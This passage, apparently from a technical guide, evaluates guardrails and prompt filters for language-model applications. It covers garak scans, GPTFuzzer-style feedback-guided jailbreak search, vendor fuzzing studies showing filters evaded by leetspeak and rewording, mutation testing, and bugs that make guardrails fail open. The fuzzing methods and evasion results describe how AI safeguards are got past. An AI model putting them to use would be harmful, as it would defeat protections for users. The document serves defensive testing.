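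Some detectors search for keywords and others are trained classifiers. Two detectors can disagree widely about the same replies. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a garak run in which a model gave 127 replies to a role-play jailbreak. A keyword detector passed none of them, while a detector that looks for refusals passed 45. This may be because a model can refuse to play a character but still mention the character's name, which sets off the keyword detector.

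### One application at four levels of protection

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding guardrails to an application. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports garak scans of the ABC bot, a sample application, at four levels of protection. The first had no protection, the second added general instructions to the prompt, the third added dialogue rules that refuse unwanted topics, and the fourth added moderation, in which a language model checks both the input and the output.

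The table shows the protection rate, which is the share of replies that garak's detectors passed, for six of the twelve groups of probes:

| Probe group | No protection | Instructions | Dialogue rules added | Moderation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known malicious test strings | 4.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests for malware | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Encoded text | 90.3% | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
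| Continuing offensive text | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Leaking training data | 76.8% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |

Role-play jailbreaks are the only group in which adding moderation lowered the score. The detailed report for the third level, NVIDIA's *garak run*, suggests the drop was probably due to chance. The 61.3% is the average of 15 probe scores that range from 0% to 100%. garak collected five replies per prompt, and the scores are consistent with one prompt per probe, so the average is based on about 75 replies. If the replies are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such averages is up to 8 points, nearly as large as the drop. Newer versions of garak can calculate confidence intervals, which would make this uncertainty easier to see.

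The average also combines detectors with conflicting results. One probe scored 50% because one detector passed every reply and the other passed none, so the score does not mean that half the attacks failed.

The same run included a thirteenth group, which tests strings that language models often process badly. The bot scored 4.8% on it, but NVIDIA's summary table leaves this group out.

These results are mainly of historical interest because the run dates from December 2023 and the bot used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old model. NVIDIA acknowledges that it did not test whether the guardrails block legitimate requests.

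### A newer scan of the same bot

Martin (2026), in *docs*, a proposed update to NVIDIA's documentation from March 2026, replaces these results with scans of the bot running on Llama 3.3 70B. The preview of the updated NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* has sixteen groups, including these:

| Probe group | No protection | Instructions | Dialogue rules added | Moderation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
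| Role-play jailbreaks | 16% | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| Direct prompt injection | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Injection hidden in other text | 99% | 29% | 99% | 100% |
| Unwanted topics | 45% | 13% | 45% | 47% |
| Saved prompts from Tree of Attacks, an adaptive method | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

This time, moderation raised the score on role-play jailbreaks from 25% to 100%. It made little difference to the scores on unwanted topics or on the saved prompts from the adaptive attack.

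The two scans are not comparable, because the role-play group now has three probes instead of 15 and garak summarises each group by its lower quartile (the score that about a quarter of the probes fall at or below) instead of its average. For the 15 scores from 2023, the average is 61.3% but the lower quartile is 40% to 45%, depending on how it is calculated. In a large group, the lower quartile can also be 100% even if almost a quarter of the probes score less.

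According to the second column, adding instructions lowered the score in 12 of the 16 groups, and the score usually recovered once NVIDIA added dialogue rules. It is hard to see why a bare model would resist every direct injection while a model with protective instructions would resist almost none. A swap of the bare-model and instructions columns would explain this, because the instructions would then help in those 12 groups, as they did in most groups of the older scan, but nothing in the proposal confirms a swap. An automated reviewer pointed out that some figures contradict the accompanying text, which still includes the claim that instructions can help.

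The newer scan also leaves out legitimate requests, so a team that used either table to choose its guardrails would not know how many customers those guardrails wrongly block.

### Testing the same toolkit's filters separately

NVIDIA also has tools that test each kind of guardrail individually, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*. Red Hat (2026), which sells a platform for running these guardrails, tested two NeMo prompt filters on public datasets of attacks and legitimate prompts:

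| | Pattern rules | DeBERTa classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Attacks blocked | 16.5% | 82.3% |
| Legitimate prompts blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median time per prompt | 14 ms | 45 ms |

The figures imply that about 57% of the prompts were attacks, so a filter that blocked every prompt would have been about 57% accurate, better than the pattern rules.

The classifier may have trained on some of these public prompts, which would inflate its score. Even so, this small test measures how many attacks the filter itself stops and how many legitimate prompts it blocks, neither of which the scans of the ABC bot measure.

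### How feedback guides the search

garak's probes mostly send a prepared list of prompts in order. A feedback-guided fuzzer instead uses each reply to decide what to try next. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, brought this method to language models, taking their inspiration from the fuzzer AFL. Their program starts with a pool of jailbreak templates written by people, each with a slot for a harmful question. It then repeats four steps:

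1. Choose a template from the pool.
2. Have a language model write a variation of it.
3. Insert a question, send the result to the target model and have a judge score the reply.
4. Add the variation to the pool if it succeeded, and update the record of the template it came from.

The program stops when it has used up its allowance of queries or met another stopping rule.

In the first step, the program has to balance templates that have worked before against those it has hardly tried. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues tested gives each template this score and picks the highest:

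score = r̄ + c × √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward so far, n is the number of times the program has chosen it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets how strongly the rule favours less-used templates. Suppose that after 100 rounds, with c = 0.5, one template has an average reward of 0.30 from 49 tries and another has had no success in 4 tries. Their scores are

0.30 + 0.5 × √(9.21/50) ≈ 0.51

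0 + 0.5 × √(9.21/5) ≈ 0.68

The program picks the second template because four failures are too few to rule it out. Yu and colleagues worried that the program could still spend too long on the descendants of one early success under this rule. Their preferred method arranges the templates in a tree, sometimes returns to an older template, and reduces the reward as a line of descendants gets longer.

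They measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful questions for which an attack gets a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best of 77 human-written templates succeeded on 20 of 100 questions, the best five together on 47, and all 77 together on 54.

Yu and colleagues report success rates above 90% for their fuzzer against this model, even when it started from templates that had failed. But part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since one of their experiments allowed 500 queries per question, compared with 77 for the fixed templates. They also tested the model's own refusals, so the results don't measure how well a separate filter would have worked.

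### When the search learns from mistakes

Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to judge the replies. It recognised 94.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, a classifier with these error rates would flag about 9 of them, plus 27 failed attacks, so three-quarters of the reported successes would be false.

In a fixed test, somebody has to read those 27 false alarms. They do more damage in a feedback loop, because the program adds the templates to its pool and makes more like them. The search can then find weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

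A fuzzer that tests a prompt filter doesn't need a judge for replies, but its search can go wrong when a variation loses the original prompt's meaning. If "paint the teapot purple" becomes "the painted teapot is purple" and the filter rightly allows it, the fuzzer records a missed attack and generates more harmless variations like it. A team therefore has to check throughout the search, not just at the end, that each variation the filter allows is still an attack.

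A verdict of "blocked" or "allowed" also gives the fuzzer little guidance, because it doesn't show how close an attack came to getting through. A team that owns the filter can use the classifier's score instead. With a threshold of 0.70, a variation that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.75 is still blocked, but the fuzzer can use it as the starting point for further variations. An outside attacker usually sees only the verdict, so a search guided by scores may find faults faster than an attacker would.

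### Two security companies' experiments

Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, published in March 2026, tested four unnamed models. Three were chat models and the fourth was a content filter that labels prompts as harmful or benign. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took four questions about building weapons and generated 100 variations of each. The table gives the number that succeeded:

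| Target | Question A | Question B | Question C | Question D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed chat model | 5 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| First open chat model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second open chat model | 20 | 63 | 24 | 75 |
| Open content filter | 98 | 99 | 97 | 98 |

Unit 42 calls the filter the weakest of the four, but it counted success differently for the filter than for a chat model. A variation succeeded against a chat model if the reply contained information about the weapon's ingredients, whereas the filter only had to label the variation benign. A garbled question could pass the filter and still get no useful answer from any model.

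The conclusion is firmer for question D, where the closed model gave the information for 90 of the 100 variations and the filter allowed 98 of the same 100. So at least 88 variations both passed the filter and got the information from the model. If Unit 42 judged the replies correctly, those 88 still conveyed the request and the filter should have blocked them.

It is less clear that the variations fooled the filter. Unit 42 doesn't report what the filter did with the four original questions, and the filter may have allowed those too. Unit 42 also didn't test legitimate requests.

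The closed model's results ranged from 5 to 90 depending on the question, which is another reason to spread test cases over many originals.

*Exposing the Blind Spots* (Urian, Tecliceanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype fuzzer from CrowdStrike, another security company. The fuzzer chooses text transformations based on how well each has worked. A set of rules, a language model and a trained classifier score the replies.

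CrowdStrike reports that the target's "refusal score" was 0.971 at baseline, 0.875 with altered capitalisation and 0.681 with leetspeak. If the score is the share of prompts refused, the share not refused rose from 2.9% at baseline to 31.9% with leetspeak. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. A model that doesn't refuse a leetspeak prompt may have misunderstood it and replied with nonsense. Like GPTFuzzer's results, these concern the model's own refusals.

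Neither study measures the benefit of feedback. Unit 42 based its method on genetic algorithms, which use feedback to improve each generation, but it reports results for the same 100 variations of each question on all four models. CrowdStrike compares a baseline with two fixed transformations, both of which an ordinary template suite could include.

Both companies have a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks sells Prisma AIRS, which inspects prompts and replies, and CrowdStrike has used its prototype in the red-team tests it sells.

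### Fixed probes or adaptive search

CrowdStrike argues that fixed templates can't keep up with attackers who adapt. In *Does Fuzzing LLMs Actually Work?*, Sauter describes typical fuzzing as sending static inputs and calls it "rarely successful" against language-model applications. She was writing for Promptfoo, whose tool generates attacks. Derczynski and colleagues, whose own scanner relies mostly on fixed probes, also concede that a fixed plan can be brittle and covers only a limited part of what people might type.

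Yu and colleagues, for example, describe a jailbreak template that worked on one version of ChatGPT, failed on a later version, and worked again after they added text at the beginning. A fixed test containing only the original template would have wrongly shown the vulnerability as fixed.

But the strength of an adaptive test depends on its attacker. garak includes an adaptive probe in which a language model converses with the target and tries to provoke toxic replies. In 2024, the attacking model was a version of GPT-2, which was already old and weak. It got toxic replies 2.9% of the time from GPT-4 and 1.0% of the time from GPT-3.5. In the newer scan of the ABC bot, the bot also scored at least 98% at every level against the group of probes based on this method, while most of the saved prompts from Tree of Attacks got through. Replaying good attacks from an old search can be a harder test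 than running a new search with a weak attacker.

In a CI gate, fixed probes have the advantage of testing the old and new versions of a filter on the same inputs. Derczynski and colleagues reject using garak as a benchmark, partly because users configure each run differently. A team can still compare its own runs if it keeps the probes, settings and version of garak the same. The version matters because garak changes quickly. Rubinlake's *Garak Evaluar* lists three releases between May and September 2026.

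An adaptive search gives each version different inputs, and its results depend heavily on chance. Suppose a team runs 20 searches of 500 queries against each version of the teapot filter, and 8 break the old version while 14 break the new one. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time, so the new version may not be worse. At the made-up prices used for the nightly tests, the 20,000 filter calls and 20,000 paraphrases would cost $14.40. That is affordable for a release but expensive for every pull request, given that the result is still uncertain.

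Testing a new version only with saved attacks that broke the old one biases the comparison toward the new version. If the new version blocks 30 of 50 saved attacks, it will seem better, because the search selected attacks that the old version missed and the old version therefore scores zero. But the new version may have 50 different weaknesses that nobody has searched for. To compare the two fairly, the team would have to search against both and try each set of attacks on the other version.

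The saved attacks are still useful as regression cases. If the team runs the adaptive search with the nightly tests, a new finding leads to a fix without blocking unrelated changes.

### Hard limits on outputs and permissions

Some developers think this effort is misplaced. The blog post *Prompt Fuzzing is Pointless*, by ctrlaidel, mentions fuzzing only in its title and mainly attacks "prompt hardening", the practice of adding defensive instructions to a prompt. ctrlaidel argues that a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents as one stream of text, so defensive instructions make a harmful output less likely but can't rule it out. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually get one, so in ctrlaidel's view developers should limit what the output can do.

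In the example, the model supplies an expression such as "2+2" to a calculator tool, and the application runs it as Python code. In a demonstration, a hostile server takes the model's place and supplies a command that writes a file, and the application runs that too. ctrlaidel's remedy is a grammar, a formal description of the permitted text, that allows only numbers, spaces, brackets and the four arithmetic operators. In grammar-constrained decoding, the software that runs the model removes every token that would break the grammar before it selects the next token.

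That wouldn't have helped in the demonstration, because the attacker controlled the server. The application has to check the expression before running it, as ctrlaidel also recommends. With this check in place, the file-writing command fails however the attacker words the prompt, which no prompt filter can guarantee.

But a grammar controls the form of an output, not its purpose. Suppose the teapot shop has a painting tool that accepts ten colours, including purple. An injected instruction to paint the teapot purple then produces a valid command. The shop also needs to limit permissions, for example by requiring the customer to confirm the colour. Free-text answers are even harder to constrain, because no practical grammar separates harmful paragraphs from helpful ones.

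Unit 42 advises teams to run fuzzing tests whenever a model, prompt or filter changes, check outputs, and give each tool the fewest permissions it needs. A scan can't replace output checks and permission limits. Derczynski and colleagues state that garak doesn't cover code execution or weak access controls, so the calculator application could pass a garak scan and still run an attacker's code.

The limits are software too, and a mistake in the grammar or the permission check could let a harmful command through. They are easier to test than a classifier because their rules are exact. For the calculator, a developer can state that the application never runs an expression containing a letter or a quotation mark, and have Hypothesis search for a counterexample on every commit.

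## Planted faults and bug reports

A test suite may pass because the filter works or because the tests are too weak to detect a fault. A team can find out which by breaking the filter on purpose and checking whether the suite fails. Bug reports are also useful evidence because they describe faults developers introduced by accident.

### Safety rules removed from a prompt

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, planted faults in an application that sorts support tickets. The application asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to choose a department for each ticket, under safety rules such as a ban on asking for passwords. One faulty prompt left out key safety rules. Another, the "bias" variant, changed how the model chose departments. A CI gate compared both with the original prompt on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets:

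| | Original prompt | Safety rules removed | "Bias" variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support, safety rules followed | 96.7% | 0% | 88.3% |
| Customer support, correct department | 28.3% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| IT, safety rules followed | 93.3% | 0% | 91.5% |
| IT, correct department | 38.3% | 40.0% | 37.3% |

The gate rejected both faulty prompts on both sets of tickets. Removing the safety rules slightly improved the choice of department, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have let that change through.

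A fault that makes all 120 replies fail is easy to catch. It is also unclear why a model would break a rule in every reply just because the prompt no longer states it. The altered prompt may have encouraged violations, or something mechanical, such as a missing field, may have triggered the check. Maiorano doesn't publish the full prompts. In an example from the paper's appendix that looks more like an everyday mistake, an update dropped one policy reminder and violations rose from 0% to 12%. If a fault affected only one reply in a hundred, 60 tickets would have a 55% chance of missing it.

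The "bias" result on IT tickets is much weaker evidence. The percentages are consistent with 56 of 60 replies following the rules under the original prompt and 54 of 59 under the variant, so violations rose from four to five. The other scores also changed by only a case or two. A gate this sensitive might reject an unchanged prompt, and Maiorano reports no repeat run of the original to rule this out.

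The same paper contains a larger decline that nobody planted. Maiorano compared two versions of the ordinary prompt, running each three times on 200 customer-support tickets and 200 IT tickets. With the newer version, the share of replies that followed the safety rules fell from 97.3% to 89.0% on customer-support tickets and from 95.7% to 87.5% on IT tickets. The gate rejected the "bias" variant, whose share fell by about as much on customer-support tickets. Maiorano discusses the newer version's accuracy and speed but gives no gate decision for it.

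### A gate that ran for four weeks

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed another gate through 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases of a marketing assistant. Here the gate judged real builds, with no planted faults. Each run sent the assistant between 13 and 133 test questions, including prompt injections, and calculated five scores:

| Score | Required | Range over 38 runs |
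|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | At least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept between messages | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96–100% |
| Evidence cited where needed | At least 80% | 50–100% |

The gate promotes a build that meets all five requirements. It rolls back a build if any score is far below its requirement (below 56% for evidence), and holds any other build for a person to review. It rolled back the first two builds, which cited evidence in 50% of the cases that needed it, and promoted the other 36.

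Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some scores left out. The gate would have promoted both rejected builds without the evidence score, while removing the safety score would have changed no decisions. But this analysis counts a build as a severe failure only if the full gate rejected it, so it can't reveal bad builds that the full gate missed.

The safety score never changed between runs that used the same set of questions. It was 97% in all nine runs with 59 questions, 97% in all nine with 86, and 96% in all eight with 106. The assistant may have been equally safe in every build, or the score may have been too insensitive to show a difference. Maiorano could have tested this by switching off the assistant's input guardrail in one build and checking whether the score fell.

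An AI judge read 40 replies that had passed the automated checks and rejected nine for faults such as invented product features, which suggests that the gate missed some bad replies.

The published outline of the gate's code also contains a mistake. It treats a higher number as better for every score, including response time. A gate built exactly as outlined would promote none of the 38 builds, because all of them responded faster than the 15-second limit. The real gate promoted 36, so it must work differently. A team that copied the outline would discover the mistake as soon as it tried the gate on a build that should pass.

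### Planting faults in a filter

Software testers call a copy of a program with one planted fault a mutant. For the teapot filter, a team could plant these faults:

| Planted fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the pattern for "give the teapot a purple coat" | Template attacks containing that phrase |
| Raise the blocking threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 | Recall gate |
| Lower the blocking threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 | False-positive gate |
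| Check the text before cleaning it | Attacks with unusual spacing |
| Allow text when the classifier times out | Outage test |
| Skip the filter for uploaded documents | Test of the whole application |

Swapping the order of two steps can produce a fault that is hard to catch. In the Hypothesis example, the toy filter missed some orders if it cut the text before collapsing repeated spaces. Here is the same fault as a mutant, with a limit of 200 characters instead of 40:

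```python
def blocks(text):
    text = " ".join(text.split())
    return PHRASE in text[:200]

def blocks_mutant(text):
    text = text[:200]
    return PHRASE in " ".join(text.split())
```

The earlier test puts up to 100 dots before the phrase and up to five spaces between its words. Its longest text has 100 + 20 + 15 = 135 characters, so neither version cuts anything and the mutant passes the test.

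To catch the mutant, the developer has to allow up to 177 dots, the most that the correct version can handle. By the earlier formula, with 200 in place of 40, the mutant then misses the order in 30 of the 178 × 5 = 890 possible texts. If Hypothesis drew 100 texts evenly at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − 30/890)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

### Scoring the suite

The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the suite catches, leaving out faults that have no effect:

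mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − faults with no effect)

Some planted faults have no effect. For example, deleting a pattern changes nothing if another pattern matches all the same texts. No test could catch that change, so counting it as a miss would make the suite look worse than it is. Someone has to examine each uncaught fault to decide whether it has an effect.

Suppose the team plants 40 faults:

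| Kind of fault | Planted | No effect | Caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern deleted | 30 | 3 | 26 | 96% |
| Threshold moved | 4 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| Steps swapped | 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Text allowed after an error | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 40 | 4 | 30 | 83% |

The overall score of 83% is high mainly because deleted patterns are easy to plant and catch. It doesn't show that the suite catches none of the faults that let text through after an error, so the team should report a score for each kind of fault.

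The team should also run the suite several times on the unchanged filter. The zero-failure gate described earlier stops an unchanged filter in 63% of runs, so it would appear to catch most planted faults even if it detected none. If verdicts vary between runs, the team should also run the suite several times on each mutant.

At the made-up prices used earlier, running the pull-request tests once on each of 40 mutants would cost about $10 and take two hours. That is too slow to do for every change but reasonable once a month, or after somebody rewrites part of the suite.

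### Bugs that property-based tests found

People plant only the faults they can think of, but property-based tests can also find faults that nobody expected. Researchers have tested this on ordinary software by having AI agents write the tests.

Maaz and colleagues tested Python packages with an agent and judged only 32% of the bug reports they checked to be both valid and worth sending to the maintainers. They selected five bugs to report, and maintainers merged patches for three. One was in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, where a function meant to split a dictionary into chunks kept returning the first chunk. If the code that splits long prompts for a filter had this fault, the filter would repeatedly check the start of a prompt and never the rest.

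Another merged patch fixed a fault in tokenizers, a Hugging Face library that splits text for language models. The fault was a missing bracket in a colour code for a display tool, so it didn't affect how the library splits text. A fourth report concerned a function that gave every list the same hash. A filter that stored its verdicts under such hashes could give one list of messages the verdict for another.

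The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug, not counting the time people spent reading the reports. Ranking them helped, since 18 of the 21 with the highest possible score were valid.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten large programs. Two of these, vLLM and SGLang, are serving engines, which run language models and answer requests to them. The others are databases, compilers, system programs and deep-learning libraries.

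| | Serving engines | Other eight programs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | 66 | 114 | 180 |
| Confirmed, new | 8 | 57 | 65 |
| Of these, fixed | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Confirmed, already reported by others | 36 | 8 | 44 |
| Rejected | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Awaiting an answer | 21 | 47 | 68 |

The tests found real bugs in the serving engines, but other people had already found most of the confirmed ones. The researchers counted a known bug only if its first public report came after the model's training data ended, so the model can't have reproduced it from that data.

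Of the 180 reported bugs, 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs. The other 156 (87%) were wrong results, which a test that checks only for crashes would miss. In the database ArangoDB, for example, replacing text in an empty string returned a null value instead of an empty string. The agent's test found this by comparing the result with the output of Python's replacement function. Filters often use similar functions to clean text.

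The tests often raise false alarms, even though few reports were rejected. In a separate sample of 30 raw failures, the researchers judged only nine to be real bugs. Before they reported anything, an AI agent discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and the researchers read each remaining candidate that they reported.

Property-based tests don't replace specialised fuzzers. On the two compilers, MetaMut found 23 crashes and GrayC found 4, while the agent's tests found 4 that both fuzzers missed.

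Naziri and colleagues also found that some documented behaviour is hard to test because a program's output doesn't show it. The job scheduler cronie, for example, doesn't report whether it reads a line as a setting or as a job. The agent worked around this by writing 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, before the line in question, so that cronie would return an error if it read the line as another setting. A prompt filter has a similar problem, because "allow" can mean either that the text looked harmless or that the filter didn't read all of it. If the filter reported how many characters it had read, a test could distinguish the two cases.

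### Defects in guardrail libraries

None of the ten programs is a guardrail library, so the evidence for guardrail libraries comes from advisories and issue trackers. A brief search of these sources found only a few relevant defects, though the trackers may contain many more.

The clearest case is Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (July 2026), a report on an open-source component that checks text for language-model applications. The component accepts regular expressions in requests and runs them without a time limit. One request with a badly constructed pattern can occupy a worker process indefinitely, and four such requests can stop the whole detector in its standard setup. Users then either lose access to the model or reach it unfiltered, depending on how the surrounding system handles the outage.

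Red Hat's public advisory, *CVE-2026-15154*, rates the flaw as Moderate. Customers normally reach the detector only through another program, which makes an attack harder. An internal security audit, rather than a property-based test, found the flaw. The audit apparently used Anthropic's AI model Mythos.

Fixing a slow pattern can create a new fault, as happened in fastapi-guard, which filters requests to websites rather than prompts. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53539* (2025) describes patterns so inefficient that one request of a few kilobytes could make a service unresponsive for hours. The developers limited the length of text the patterns could match. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1360* (2026), the patterns then missed attacks longer than the limit. The repaired filter would have passed a speed test, so a team also needs to check that it still blocks long attacks.

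Length limits affect prompt filters too. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a 2024 discussion of an injection detector, a user reported that it missed injections in long texts. A reply partly blamed the model's limited context length and recommended handling the limit in the code that runs the model. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* gives a limit of 512 tokens and advises developers to split longer prompts and scan every part. Such a limit becomes a security fault if a developer overlooks this advice.

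Other faults block legitimate text. Protect AI had to change the invisible-text scanner in its LLM Guard library to allow line breaks and tabs. A user of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, venki-lfc, reported in *bug: content blocked for any user query by content safety check* that even "Hi!" triggered a block. The cause may have been the user's configuration, partly copied from NVIDIA's getting-started guide, rather than the library's code. Either way, a test with one harmless greeting would have caught the fault.

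### Filters that don't run

A correct filter offers no protection if the application loses the filter's rules or ignores its output. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway between applications and language models, had a fault much like the deleted pattern in the table of planted faults. Prasad explains in *Fixing a Frustrating Bug in LiteLLM Guardrails* that changing one setting of a content filter, such as whether it masks or blocks text, could erase all its custom patterns. The settings page sent the patterns to the server only if the user had changed them, and the server treated missing patterns as deleted. Tests that load the filter from a fixed configuration file would never trigger this bug. A useful test would save a filter, edit one setting, reload the filter and check that everything else is unchanged.

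*Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* lists further faults from LiteLLM's issue tracker, some of which developers may since have fixed. In one, the gateway ran an Amazon Bedrock guardrail but then passed on the original text instead of the blocked or altered version. In another, it reached the step that runs guardrails before attaching them to the request. A test that calls the guardrail directly would pass in both cases.

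A guardrail can also leak data while giving correct verdicts. LiteLLM reported an incident in which request headers could end up in its logs if a custom guardrail returned the whole request. A test could put a made-up password in a header and search the logs for it.

Some products let text through by design when a check fails. Their documentation gives these defaults:

| Product | Problem | Default |
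|---|---|---|
| Mend | A guardrail fails with an error | The request can continue |
| Fiddler | The service is unreachable | Block |
| Fiddler | An internal check fails or times out | Allow |
| Vigil Guard | The service is unreachable | Return an error |

Mend's *Error handling* calls the first of these "fail-safe", although the guardrail fails open. This happens even when a model name is misspelled, so a typo could switch off a check while the application kept running. Fiddler has separate settings for a lost connection and an internal timeout. A team that tests only the lost connection would see the filter block the request and might wrongly assume that it also blocks after an internal timeout. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a product that blocks by default and makes failing open optional.

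The package itself can also be malicious. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026) records that an attacker published a harmful version of the guardrails-ai library on 11 May 2026. Researchers identified it within about two hours. Tests of a filter's verdicts aren't designed to detect a malicious package. Snyk's *guardrails-ai* lists one known vulnerability in the library's latest version, a high-severity code injection.

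None of these reports credits a property-based test or a fuzzer with finding the fault. That is weak evidence against the methods, because developers whose own tests reveal a fault usually fix it before release and have no reason to publish an advisory.
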